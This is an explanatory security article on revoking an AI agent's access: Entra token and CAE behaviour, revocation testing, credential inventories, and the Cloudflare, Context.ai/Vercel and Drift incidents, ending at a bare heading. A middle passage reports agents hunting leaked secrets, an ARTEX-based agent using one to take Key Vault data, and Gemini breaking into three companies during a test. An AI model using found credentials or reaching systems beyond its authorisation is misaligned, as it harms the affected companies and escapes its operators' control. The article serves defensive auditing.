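Unlike deleting a key, which is a single action, disabling an account also involves any tokens and sessions the account has already obtained. Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, issues tokens for Microsoft 365 and for many other companies' applications. Microsoft says agents most commonly reach resources with the identity and permissions of a signed-in user.

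Suppose the support agent works through an employee's Entra account, and the administrator has to shut it down at 17:00. Microsoft tells administrators to disable the account, revoke its refresh tokens and disable the user's registered devices. Entra Diff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that a June 2026 revision added instructions for taking the first two steps on the administration website. Disabling the devices still requires the PowerShell command line.

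After these steps, the account can't get new tokens from Entra. Access tokens the agent already has may still work, because services validate them locally by default. Microsoft gives each token a random default lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes (75 on average), although some of its documentation gives the default as one hour. The lifetime can also depend on the application, the resource and the customer's settings. A token issued at 16:59 with a 90-minute lifetime would work until 18:29, so the auditor should plan for 90 minutes, not an hour.

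CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens (CM0077)* (2025), a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, also states that nobody can revoke Microsoft 365 access tokens and that they stay valid until they expire. This isn't always true. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a report on tests by the security company ERNW, describes earlier work by Fabian Bader on Microsoft Graph, the common interface to mail, files and other Microsoft data. He found that after an administrator had disabled or deleted an account, Graph sometimes rejected ordinary tokens before they expired. Bader made only one series of measurements, so an auditor shouldn't rely on early rejection.

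OAuth's revocation standard (Lodderstedt et al.) would not solve this problem. Entra doesn't support it, according to Insinuator, and even if Entra did, the standard would make little difference to self-contained tokens. Microsoft has also decided against having services look up every token, because it considers the extra request too burdensome at its scale. It tried shorter token lifetimes but found that they made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk.

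When the employee logs in to a web application through Entra, the browser receives one session token from Entra and another from the application. Microsoft notes that Entra cannot directly revoke the application's token, and that the application may never send the user back to Entra while that token is valid. If the shop's administration site issues seven-day cookies, the agent's login from Thursday could still work several days after Friday's shutdown.

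The application can end the session earlier if it detects that the account is disabled. Entra's provisioning service, which copies account changes to other applications, typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes. The auditor has to check whether the application receives these updates, and whether it then ends existing sessions or only blocks new logins.

### Continuous Access Evaluation

Some Microsoft services use Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) so that they can respond to important account events before a token expires. Entra notifies these services when such an event occurs. Microsoft lists five: an administrator disables or deletes the account, someone changes or resets its password, an administrator turns on multifactor authentication for it, an administrator revokes all its refresh tokens, or Microsoft's software detects a high risk that the account has been compromised.

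At 17:00, the administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens. The agent's software still has an access token for Exchange, Microsoft's email service, but with CAE, Entra sends the event to Exchange. When the agent next presents its token, Exchange validates it and checks for events about that user. It finds one, refuses the request with a 401 error and directs the software back to Entra for a new token. The software presents its revoked refresh token, and Entra refuses to issue a new access token because the account is disabled.

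Microsoft aims to respond in near real time but warns that events may take up to 15 minutes to arrive. ERNW measured the delay for Microsoft's four documented services, testing each event three times and sending a request every ten seconds. Most revocations in SharePoint and Teams took 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset, and Graph varied from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. ERNW cautions that three measurements per event are only a rough guide.

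Another limitation is that ERNW stopped each measurement at the first 401 error, whereas Aikido continued until several minutes had passed without a success. If Microsoft's servers receive an event at different times, as Google's do with a deletion, some may have accepted the token after another had refused it. ERNW's figures are therefore best read as minimum revocation windows.

Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. ERNW requested tokens for many of Microsoft's own services and could read the tokens for 740 of them. Only 33, or about 4.5%, carried the marker for CAE support. Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and other secrets, was not among them. An agent with an unexpired Key Vault token might therefore read a database password that nobody has revoked before the token expires, much as an AWS key could once be used to create a new key.

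It isn't enough for the service to support CAE either, because the client has to ask for a CAE token with each token request. ERNW saw Microsoft's own applications request ordinary tokens even when the service supported CAE. Microsoft offers no public interface for other companies to add CAE to their own services, although one of its network products provides some indirect protection. So if the shop's own MCP server accepts Entra tokens and validates them locally, it won't be notified through CAE that an account is disabled.

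The rules are different for an agent that has its own account. Microsoft explains that disabling an agent identity stops it from receiving new tokens, but this doesn't settle whether its existing tokens still work. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* covers service principals, the accounts that applications use. CAE works for these accounts only on requests to Graph, and only if the developer opts in. CAE doesn't cover managed identities, which are accounts whose credentials Microsoft handles automatically. An agent that uses its own account to reach SharePoint without going through Graph is therefore not protected by CAE, even though SharePoint supports CAE for employees.

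CAE also lets tokens last longer, up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies mainly on events rather than expiry to end access. This works if an event occurs and reaches the service, but removing a user from a group does not trigger one, and Microsoft warns that the change can take up to a day to take effect. If the administrator only removes the employee's account from the group that can read customer files, the agent may keep reading them well into Saturday. For urgent cases, Microsoft advises also revoking the user's sessions, which does trigger an event.

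In ERNW's sample, only 7 of the 33 supporting services issued the longer tokens. According to Insinuator, administrators can avoid them by setting a sign-in frequency, which controls how often users must log in again. Entra then goes back to issuing tokens that last 60 to 90 minutes. This setting is useful to an auditor because it limits access after a missed event to 90 minutes, and CAE can still end access sooner.

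### Shared Signals and the session-revoked event

Microsoft based CAE on the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, an OpenID Foundation standard that defines particular security events. A companion standard, the Shared Signals Framework, defines how one organisation's service, the transmitter, sends security events to another, the receiver. Each event is a signed message that identifies a subject, such as a user or a session, and what changed.

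One of these is the session-revoked event, which a transmitter sends to announce that a particular session has ended. Suppose the shop's issuer and its help-desk product both supported the framework. When the administrator ended the employee's session, the issuer would send the event to the help-desk product, which should then stop accepting its own seven-day cookie for that session. Entra can't revoke that cookie directly. Unlike OAuth token revocation, in which the client notifies the issuer, Shared Signals has the issuer notify the services that grant access.

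The receiver must still match the subject of the event to one of its own sessions, which can fail if the issuer identifies the employee by a number and the help-desk product has only her email address. It must also pass the event to every component that makes access decisions, since an event can reach the receiver without reaching the gateway in front of an agent's tools. If the receiver confirms delivery, the auditor knows only that the message arrived. She has to try the old cookie to find out whether the session has ended.

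### Testing a revocation

Before the revocation, the auditor lists the agent's credentials, including refresh tokens, browser cookies and a separate access token for each service. She uses each one to make a harmless request, such as reading a test record, to confirm that it works. She obtains new access tokens just before the administrator acts, because if a token had only two minutes left, its normal expiry could be mistaken for a fast revocation. If the organization uses Entra, she tests one token with CAE and one without, since the agent's software might request either. Entra's sign-in logs show which kind it issued.

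As a control, she also prepares a second credential of the same kind, which the administrator will not revoke. During the test, she uses both credentials from the same places. If both stop working, the cause may be a network fault or a rate limit, so the refusals are not evidence that the revocation worked.

How long she continues depends on the credential:

| Credential | Keep probing for at least | Reason |
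|---|---|---|
| Google API key | 30 minutes | The longest measured window was nearly 23 minutes |
| AWS key, Google service account key or newer Gemini key | 10 minutes | Measured delays were a minute or less, but the evidence is thin |
| Entra access token without CAE | Until the token expires, normally within 90 minutes | A service may not learn of the revocation |
| Entra access token with CAE | Until the token expires, which can take 28 hours | The event may not arrive |
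| An application's own session cookie | Until the session should expire | The issuer cannot end it directly |

Leon recommends the 30 minutes for Google keys, and the 10 minutes is a cautious margin. In both cases the auditor should also keep probing until she has seen no success for several minutes. Four requests a second for 28 hours would be excessive, so for a CAE token she can probe rapidly for the first 15 minutes and then every few minutes until it expires. A success after the first 15 minutes means the event has taken longer than Microsoft's stated maximum or has not arrived.

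She sends the probes from several regions, including the agent's usual location, and opens a new connection each time. She reports each region's results separately, because an average could hide one where the key still works. If she repeats the test with the same Entra account, she has to wait after the administrator re-enables it, because a refusal in the second test could otherwise be left over from the first. Microsoft says SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the account as active, and Exchange typically takes 35 to 40 minutes.

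Once the probes no longer succeed, she compares the current list of keys, accounts, permissions and grants with the list from before the revocation. She investigates every addition, looks for restored keys, and searches the logs for anything the old credentials did during the window, such as reading a stored password or starting a job. If the deleted credential was a Google API key, she checks for restored keys again after 30 days, when it can no longer be restored.

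Her finding for the shop's Google key might read: "The administrator deleted the key at 17:00. A server last accepted it at 17:14. After that, every probe from three regions failed through the end of the test at 17:45, while the control key kept working. At 17:50 the project contained no new or restored keys."

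## Credentials missing from the list: Cloudflare's 2023 rotation and secrets in public code

Even if the auditor wrote a similar finding for every key on her list, the agent might still get in with a credential missing from the list. Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects other companies' websites, had this problem in 2023. The intruder was not an AI agent, but the credentials Cloudflare overlooked would have worked just as well for one.

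### The four credentials that Cloudflare missed

In October 2023, someone broke into Okta, which manages employee logins for other businesses. On 18 October, the intruder used a token stolen from Okta to enter Cloudflare's systems. Two days later, Cloudflare announced that its security team had identified the "complete scope of compromise" and contained the incident.

The breach had exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. The company meant to rotate them all, replacing each with a new one and disabling the old. It missed one service token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed they were unused, according to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, the company's February 2024 report by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas.

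| Missed credential | What it opened |
|---|---|
| Service token for Moveworks, an outside product | Remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian systems, which hold its tickets, wiki and code |
| Service account for Smartsheet, another outside product | Administrator rights in Jira, the ticket system |
| Bitbucket service account | The source code |
| AWS service account | The systems behind an app marketplace, with no customer data and no route to the global network |

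An intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November, almost four weeks after the leak. Attempts to log in to Okta and Cloudflare's dashboard failed, but the AWS account worked. The next day, the intruder used the Moveworks token to get through Cloudflare's gateway, then the Smartsheet account to log in to the tickets and the wiki. This path used two leftover credentials, so a tester who tried the Smartsheet account from outside without the token might have been stopped at the gateway and concluded that the account no longer worked.

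Even if the four credentials really had been unused, that would have been a poor reason to keep them, because a service accepts a valid credential whether or not the company's own software uses it. Unused credentials are also the easiest to revoke, since nothing depends on them.

### Getting the intruder out

On 16 November, the intruder used the Smartsheet account's administrator rights to create a new Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary employee's. From then on, rotating the four missed credentials would not have been enough to lock the intruder out. On 22 November, the intruder installed remote-control software on the Atlassian server. Over the next day, the intruder viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to that server. Cloudflare could not confirm whether the copies had left the company, so it treated them as stolen.

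An automated alert reached the security team at 16:00 on 23 November. The team deactivated the Smartsheet account at 16:35, and found and deactivated the invented employee's account at 17:23. The intruder's last known activity was at 10:44 the next morning, 18 hours after the first deactivation, and the team removed the remote-control software at 11:59. If an auditor had tried the Smartsheet account at 17:00, the login would have been correctly refused, but the intruder could still have got in through the invented employee's account or the remote-control software.

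After that, Cloudflare no longer assumed it knew everything the intruder had touched. From 27 November to 5 January, a large part of its technical staff worked together to rotate every production credential (more than 5,000), examine 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion, and reinstall the software on every machine in the global network. They looked for newly created accounts, unused active employee accounts, and passwords and keys in tickets and source code. They also deleted recordings of browser traffic from the wiki in case any contained tokens. The intruder had tried and failed to reach a new data centre in São Paulo, so Cloudflare sent the data centre's equipment back to the manufacturers for inspection. The manufacturers found nothing, but Cloudflare still replaced the hardware.

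CrowdStrike, an outside security company, investigated separately, found no activity that Cloudflare had missed, and gave the same time for the last evidence of the intruder. This agreement provides some reassurance because CrowdStrike was looking specifically for remaining access. However, the two investigations presumably relied on many of the same logs and machines, so both could have missed an action that left no trace. Prince and colleagues explain that the company made such an extensive effort partly in case it had overlooked something in its logs. Rotating a credential protects against its misuse even if nobody has noticed that misuse.

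### A perfect score on the wrong list

Prince and colleagues do not give the exact number of credentials leaked in October, or describe any tests of the first rotation. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 leaked and Cloudflare replaced 1,996. An auditor tries every old credential on the list of completed replacements many times, from several regions and with a control. The services refuse all 1,996. Each result is correct, but she would be wrong to write that the intruder's access has ended, because the list omits the four credentials that Cloudflare did not replace.

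She tested only the paths that began with a credential on her list. If she sent ten times as many probes, she would be more certain about those 1,996 credentials but would learn nothing about the four missing from the list.

Sampling the list of replacements would also miss the four credentials. Even if she drew 60 from all 2,000 leaked credentials, she would have only about an 11% chance of picking at least one of the four. She should therefore try all 2,000, using the list from before anyone crossed off entries as replaced, unused or unimportant. Cloudflare apparently had the four on record, since its staff had judged whether they were in use.

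That fuller test could have exposed the mistake in October. By late November, it would have missed the invented employee's account, which was created after the credentials leaked, and the software on the server, which was not a Cloudflare credential.

### Testing every known key or replacing everything

Testing a key shows whether it works but doesn't change what it can access. Replacing the key makes every copy of the old one useless, including copies nobody knows about, provided the service disables the old key. For example, once the shop's database stops accepting the old password, any copies engineers pasted into files no longer work.

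Replacing "everything" still depends on a list, though. Cloudflare's staff rotated more than 5,000 credentials, and someone had to know that each one existed. A company can rely less on such a list by making the change at the service that accepts the credentials. The shop's database records every account that can log in to it. The administrator could lock all of them, close any open connections, and reopen only the accounts whose purpose she can establish, each with a new password. She would not need to know who had the old passwords. For self-contained tokens, the issuer can retire the key that signed them. Once every service stops trusting that key, none will accept a token signed with it, even one that nobody recorded.

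This is disruptive, because legitimate programs lose access too. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report from a company that sells tools for finding exposed credentials, describes why teams avoid replacing even keys they know have leaked. The same key may be in build systems, several repositories and a supplier's settings, and a team that can't find every program that depends on it often does nothing.

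The shop should first remove the support agent's read access to the places where new credentials will go, then replace the credentials, and then test the old ones. If the agent can still open the configuration file when an engineer pastes in the new database password, it can get into the database again. Cloudflare's intruder read tickets about secret rotation and about the company's response to the Okta breach. The old credentials need testing because many services accept both an old key and its replacement for a while, so that programs can switch over without an outage.

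Cloudflare's six-week effort would be excessive for one retired support agent. But the customer database may have only a dozen accounts, and the shop can spend an afternoon replacing all their passwords and trying each old one.

### Credentials that nobody issued to the agent

No administrator gave the support agent the password in the configuration file, so a list of the agent's credentials would not include it. Security companies call a credential written directly into code or settings a hardcoded secret. GitGuardian scans public code on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, and counted 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets there in 2025, 34% more than the year before.

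Many secrets found in public code never worked or have stopped working. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) were live.

Leaked credentials that still work tend to keep working. GitGuardian retested a set of credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. Fewer than one in ten of those working at the start of 2025 stopped working that year, and at that rate it would take about eight more years, or longer, for their number to halve. Aikido measured keys working for up to 23 minutes after someone deleted them, but nobody has deleted most of the credentials in GitGuardian's set in about four years.

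Of the valid secrets GitGuardian detected in 2023, 66% still work, compared with 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. If the groups are comparable, most owners who revoke a leaked credential do so within about a year, and those who haven't by then rarely do. But the groups may differ because the mix of services has changed quickly.

GitGuardian's *Validity checks* explains that GitGuardian tests a secret by sending a harmless request to the service that issued it. If the service accepts the request, the secret is valid. A refusal is harder to interpret, because some services accept a key only from approved network addresses and may return the same error for a revoked key as for a valid key used from elsewhere. In that case, GitGuardian records "failed to check" instead of "invalid". The shop's auditor has the same problem if she tests the agent's old key from her own laptop, since the service may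 refuse her and still accept the agent. GitHub's *Validity checks* describes a similar method, in which GitHub sends the secret to its issuer using the least intrusive request available.

The 64% therefore applies only to secrets that GitGuardian could test and that worked in 2022, not to all leaked secrets. GitGuardian gives no sample size for the retest, and outsiders cannot repeat it without the data. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, and its press release about the report promotes its tool for scanning machines and listing the credentials on them. The retest is still better evidence than a survey, because it records whether services accepted the credentials. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets can do little harm, for instance because they open only a test system.

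Many important credentials can't be tested this way. GitGuardian found that about 46% of the secrets it rated critical in its business customers' unresolved cases had no automatic check. The shop's database password would probably be one of them, because the database isn't reachable from outside. GitGuardian's *Set your own validity status on a secret* (2026) announced in August that customers can test such secrets themselves and send back the results, which partly solves the problem. An auditor who reads "valid" or "invalid" in that system should therefore check whether GitGuardian or the customer ran the test.

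An agent inside a company can find more secrets than the public can. GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, against 5.6% of public ones. At that rate, an agent that can read five internal repositories has an 86% chance of finding at least one that contains a secret, if the repositories are independent. Repositories at the same company are probably more alike than this assumes, and some of the secrets will no longer work, so the figure is only a rough guide. Searching only the code would also miss some secrets. In 28% of the incidents, the secret appeared only in places such as chat messages, tickets and wiki pages, and in another 4% it appeared both there and in code.

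Hiding an exposed credential doesn't end the access it gives. GitGuardian found company servers that exposed stored software to the public. Some of these servers went offline within weeks, but in several cases the credentials that had been visible there still worked.

### What agents find when they look

*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*, a sponsored Help Net Security article by GitGuardian's Dwayne McDaniel, describes a test of whether an agent would find such credentials. Researchers planted nine in a simulated repository, some in configuration files and others on side branches or only in older versions of the code. The agent ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated security testing, and had no dedicated tool for finding secrets. In some runs the researchers asked it to look for exposed secrets, and in others only to assess the repository's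 security.

The agent found eight of the nine credentials in every run where it investigated. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the instructions did not mention credentials. One key it recovered had been in only one version of the code before it was deleted. The agent then declined to use what it had found.

McDaniel does not give the number of runs. Also, someone who asks a security-testing agent to assess a repository has more or less asked it to look for secrets, while the shop's support agent, which answers questions about orders, might never look for them. The test is still good evidence of what an agent can find, which is what matters for an inventory of what it can obtain. An auditor also cannot rely on the model's refusal as a safeguard. Microsoft disclosed in November 2026 that another agent built on ARTEX had found a leaked credential in public code, used it to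 sign in to Entra, and was taking data from Azure Key Vault five minutes after it began searching.

Something similar has happened without malicious intent. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google confirmed its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May 2026, during a cybersecurity test that was unintentionally connected to the internet. Gemini guessed a password in one case and got in with live credentials from public repositories in the other two. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google confirmed the incidents only after a newspaper asked, and did not name the companies or the version of Gemini. Nothing suggests that the companies had ever dealt with the agent. If they hadn't, their auditors could have searched for credentials issued to it and found none to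 revoke.

The shop's auditor can use GitGuardian's method to test her own searches. She plants fake credentials that grant no access in places the support agent can read, then has a colleague search those places without knowing where the fakes are. Suppose the colleague finds eight of nine fakes and 16 real credentials. If real credentials are as easy to find as fake ones, the search finds about eight-ninths of them, so there are probably 18 real credentials in total. With only nine fakes, this estimate is rough. A search that finds 57% of credentials on average would still find at least eight of nine fakes about 5% of the time, and the real total would then be about 28.

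Real credentials may well be harder to find than the ones the auditor plants. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* describes research by the security company Apiiro on settings files from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a developer approves a command and tells the agent not to ask again, Claude Code saves the whole command, including any password in it. Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files. Common scanners often miss these secrets because they look for the key formats of particular services, and a password in a command can be an ordinary word. If the auditor plants only keys in standard formats, she will overestimate how well her search works.

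### What the inventory has to contain

The credential inventory for an agent has to go well beyond the credentials that someone issued to it.

| What to list | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Keys, tokens, accounts, sessions and grants issued to the agent | The issuer, each service's own records and the agent's tool settings |
| Credentials that the agent can read | Files, code and its earlier versions, tickets, chat, wiki pages, and the agent's saved commands, memory files and transcripts |
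| Accounts and credentials that the agent created | Each service's change history since the agent first had access |
| Jobs and software that can act without a new login | Schedulers and servers where the agent could make changes |
| Intermediaries that can act for the agent | MCP servers, other agents and outside companies' products |
| Leaked or easily guessed credentials for the resource | Public code, including employees' personal repositories, and the resource's own accounts |

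For each credential, the auditor also needs to know who owns it, what it gives access to, what else someone could create with it, and when and from where she last tested it. A credential marked "unused" should stay on the list until the service has rejected it.

The second row can be very long, but she doesn't have to find every copy. GitGuardian analysed data that malware had collected from 6,943 machines and found that each live secret was in about eight places on the same machine, on average. One entry covers all the copies of a password if the shop replaces it, but if the shop only deletes the copies, it has to find every one.

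### Whether the list can be complete

It is hard to prove that a credential inventory is complete, because someone can copy a database password into a chat message without accessing the database.

The auditor can estimate how many credentials she has missed by comparing two separate searches. Suppose one search finds 40 credentials, another finds 30, and 24 appear in both. The second search found 24 of the first search's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the credentials, its 30 imply a total of 50. The two searches found 46 different credentials, so about four are probably missing. This assumes that a credential found by one search is no more or less likely to be found by the other. If both searches also miss ten passwords that look like ordinary words, the estimate is still 50 when the real total is 60, so even an estimate of no missing credentials wouldn't prove that the list is complete.

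She can get closer to a complete list by starting from the resource. The agent could have found a password in any of thousands of places, but the database checks every ordinary login against its own record of accounts, so that record must include any account the agent could log in with directly. The record doesn't cover someone who controls the machine the database runs on, as Cloudflare's intruder controlled the Atlassian server, or someone who opens a backup. A service that validates self-contained tokens may also have no record of the tokens it would accept.

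A reviewer with a complete list of accounts still has to work out which ones are legitimate. From 16 November, a full list of Cloudflare's Atlassian accounts would have included the one the intruder created, and a reviewer could easily have approved it because it looked like an employee's. The shop's auditor has to match each database account to a person or program that needs it, using evidence from outside the database, such as personnel records or the settings of a running program.

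Some of those accounts will belong to intermediaries, including the MCP server and the help-desk product, which need them for legitimate work. For each intermediary, she also has to list everyone and everything that can get it to act. She can do this for the MCP server because the shop runs it. But the help-desk product runs on another company's machines, and that company decides who can use the credentials stored there.

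## The Context.ai and Drift integrations: access held by another company

The auditor can't search the help-desk company's servers for copies of the shop's credentials, or find out who else has read them. An intruder who gets into those servers can use the credentials without touching any of the shop's own systems. Vercel disclosed a breach of this kind in April 2026, and hundreds of companies that used the Drift chatbot faced one in August 2025. In both cases, the intruder used tokens that an AI product had stored for its users.

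### From an office assistant into Vercel

Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and applications for other companies, traces its breach to Context.ai, a small company that makes AI agents. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes the product involved, AI Office Suite, which the company launched for consumers in June 2025. Its agents wrote documents and presentations, and could also act in a user's other applications.

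At least one Vercel employee signed up for the suite with a work Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Agarwal (2026) explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* that an approved application stores its tokens on its own servers. The employee could therefore have stopped using the suite and wiped their laptop without affecting those tokens.

In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS systems. It hired CrowdStrike to investigate, warned one customer it believed was affected, and shut down the systems, which ended the consumer product. It learned only in April, partly from information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably stolen users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. The intruder appears to have used one of these tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace.

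Closing the servers removed Context.ai's copies of the tokens but not the intruder's, and it did not withdraw the grants, which were recorded at Google. Neither company says when the intruder first used the token, so the first use may have been before the shutdown.

According to Vercel, the intruder took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. The intruder then decrypted some customers' environment variables, settings that a program reads when it runs and that often include API keys and database passwords. Variables that customers had marked as "sensitive" were not among those decrypted. Vercel does not explain how a stolen token led to control of the whole Google account. The token may have given the intruder access to the employee's mailbox, where many services send login links and password resets.

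### Which records would have shown the grant

Suppose an auditor at Vercel had asked in February 2026 which outside AI products could read company data. She might have consulted four records.

| Record | What she would have found |
|---|---|
| Vendor contracts | Nothing, since Context.ai says that Vercel was not a customer |
| Employee directory | A current employee, correctly listed |
| Google's list of authorised applications | The application and the employee who had approved it |
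| Context.ai's token store | The employee's tokens, if Context.ai had agreed to look |

The contracts and the directory were both accurate. Comparing working accounts with a list of former employees would also have found nothing wrong, because the employee had not left.

The grant did appear in Google's records. *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise*, a guide by the cloud security company Wiz, describes where to find such grants. Google's administration website has a page of third-party applications, a log records each approval, and Google can also list the tokens that currently exist for each user. The auditor needs the token list as well as the log, because old log entries may have been deleted. If Vercel kept its logs for six months, an approval from June 2025 would have disappeared by February, but the token list would still have included the grant.

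She should search by the application's ID, because an application's displayed name can differ from the product's. Vercel published the ID of Context.ai's application so that other organisations could check for it. Vercel said the application had hundreds of users, potentially across many organisations.

Even with the right list, the auditor might have overlooked the entry. It would have looked like any other AI tool with broad permissions, and Google's records would not have shown a break-in at Context.ai. She would have had to ask who was responsible for the tool and whether the company still needed it. Context.ai, which has an interest in sharing the blame, says that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad permissions. An auditor can check this setting in her own organisation within minutes.

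Asking the vendor would have been less reliable. Even with outside investigators in March, Context.ai did not realise that the intruder had taken tokens. The suite also connected to users' other applications through another company's service, so the auditor would have had to ask whether that company stored tokens too. After the shutdown, Context.ai could truthfully have told her that the product no longer existed, but that would not have shown that the grant had ended.

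### The Drift thefts of August 2025

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Companies could connect it to Salesforce, where many keep their customer records, and to other services. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then got into Drift's AWS systems and took customers' OAuth tokens.

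*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, dates the thefts from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure may include organisations that had no data stolen, because an intruder can hold a token without using it.

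Several companies then cut off different parts of Drift's access, as Google, Salesloft and Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) report.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Drift's connection to Salesforce |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce | Disabled Drift's connection |
| Later on 28 August | Salesforce | Disabled the connections of all other Salesloft products |
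| Announced 28 August | Google | Revoked the tokens for Drift Email and disabled Drift's link to Google Workspace |
| 5 September | Salesloft | Took Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce | Restored Salesloft's other products, but not Drift |

Salesloft's first notice, on 20 August, asked administrators to disconnect Drift from Salesforce and reconnect it. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice did not mention stolen tokens. It also wrongly told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that they were not affected. On 9 August, the intruder had used Drift Email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. An auditor who relied on the first notice would have had no reason to check the mail connection, although Google apparently did not revoke those tokens until about eight days after the notice.

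The instruction to reconnect was also risky, because customers who followed it authorized Drift again and Drift received new tokens. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so the intruder may still have been in Salesloft's or Drift's systems when those tokens arrived. Salesloft does not report that anyone stole them. But even if an auditor had confirmed on 21 August that Salesforce had revoked every old token, Drift or an intruder in its systems might still have had access through new ones.

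### Confirming a revocation from outside

The tokens were on Drift's servers and the customer had no copy, so a Drift customer could not test the revocation with an access probe and had to rely on evidence from Salesforce.

A customer could first check Salesforce's list of connected applications. Flexera, which sells software for managing other software, warned that network monitoring was a poor substitute, because "Drift" in the monitoring results usually meant that someone had visited a website with the chatbot, not that the company had authorised the application. But the list is not always available, and some customers could not load Salesforce's page for managing connected applications between 18 and 24 August 2026.

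The customer could then check the logs. Larsen and colleagues recommend reviewing Drift's logins, the queries it ran and the activity of the Salesforce user through which it connected. The intruder deleted the query jobs but did not affect the logs. If a customer had not reconnected Drift, any successful login by Drift after 20 August would mean the revocation had failed for that customer.

Salesloft also published the network addresses that Drift uses, and asked customers to treat any successful login from another address with a Drift token as suspect. This check can separate a thief's requests from Drift's own, but it would not catch an intruder who sent requests from inside Drift's systems, since those would come from the expected addresses.

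Drift customers could not rely on being notified if they were affected. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, received no notification but investigated anyway and found that Drift Email had exposed one employee's mailbox. A small number of emails in the mailbox contained credentials that might still have worked, according to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, an unsigned list of victims' disclosures.

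The shop's auditor can test a vendor's product before an incident. She connects a test account to the help-desk product, creates a test customer, and asks the product's assistant for that customer's phone number. She then revokes the grant in the shop's own system, changes the phone number, and asks again. If the assistant gives the new number, the product still has access. If it gives the old one, it is using a copy.

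Vendors keep copies of customers' data. While Salesforce kept Salesloft's other products disconnected, Salesloft told customers that its AI agents would continue to work with data they had already synchronised. An agent that researches customers' accounts and another that personalises emails could therefore keep using records they could no longer fetch. To stop this, a customer has to ask the vendor to delete its copies, and the customer can't use Salesforce's logs to confirm that the vendor has done so.

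### Uninstalling, revoking and replacing

Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, was fairly precise about its response to the Drift thefts. It disconnected the application, invalidated its tokens and began removing related integrations. Many other victims said only that they had "disabled" or "disconnected" Drift, which could mean anything from removing the chatbot from a website to withdrawing its grant at Salesforce. An auditor who reads such a statement has to find out which of three separate acts took place.

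| Act | What it proves, once checked | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstalling the application | The software is gone from that device, browser or website | The vendor's tokens and any stolen copies |
| Revoking the grant at the issuer | The application can't obtain new tokens under that grant | Unexpired access tokens, other employees' grants, API keys and secrets already read |
| Replacing a secret that the application could read | The old secret no longer opens the service | Accounts that someone created with the old secret, and any secrets nobody thought to replace |

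Uninstalling is the step most easily mistaken for revocation, because the application disappears from view. Context.ai's browser extension left Google's Chrome store on 27 March, according to the security company SlashID. That prevented new installations but did not withdraw the permissions that users had already granted. Pressing "disconnect" in the vendor's product is also weak evidence of revocation, since the product may delete only its own copy of the token. The auditor should then check whether the grant still exists at Google or Salesforce.

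Revocation has to cover each kind of credential. Salesloft could deal with OAuth tokens centrally, and says it invalidated all the affected ones by replacing its client keys, the secrets its software uses to identify itself to a token issuer. Under OAuth, an application that has such a secret must present it when exchanging a refresh token, so a thief with only the refresh token and the old secret can't get a new access token. Some customers had connected Drift with API keys instead, and Salesloft told them to revoke those keys themselves in each outside service.

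Uninstalling an integration or revoking its access does not affect what the intruder has already read. Larsen and colleagues believe the Drift thefts were mainly a search for credentials. The intruder exported large volumes of Salesforce data and searched it for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support tickets were a promising place to look because customers sometimes paste credentials into them.

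The person who has to replace a secret may therefore work for a customer of the company that gave Drift access. For example, if a customer of the shop's help-desk company had pasted a database password into a ticket, and the help-desk company kept its tickets in Salesforce, the help-desk company could revoke Drift's grant, but only the customer could change the password. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that most affected companies searched their tickets for such secrets and warned the customers concerned. It was still unknown whether they did so in time.

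Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects or accounts would not remove the risk, and told them to replace their secrets first. A stolen database password still works after the Vercel project is deleted, and a customer who deletes the project may lose the only convenient list of what to replace. Wiz adds that marking a variable as "sensitive" afterwards does not protect a value that someone has already read. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October after finishing its own remediation, but an auditor at one of its customers still has to check that her company has replaced its keys.

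### Whether the stolen secrets served later intrusions

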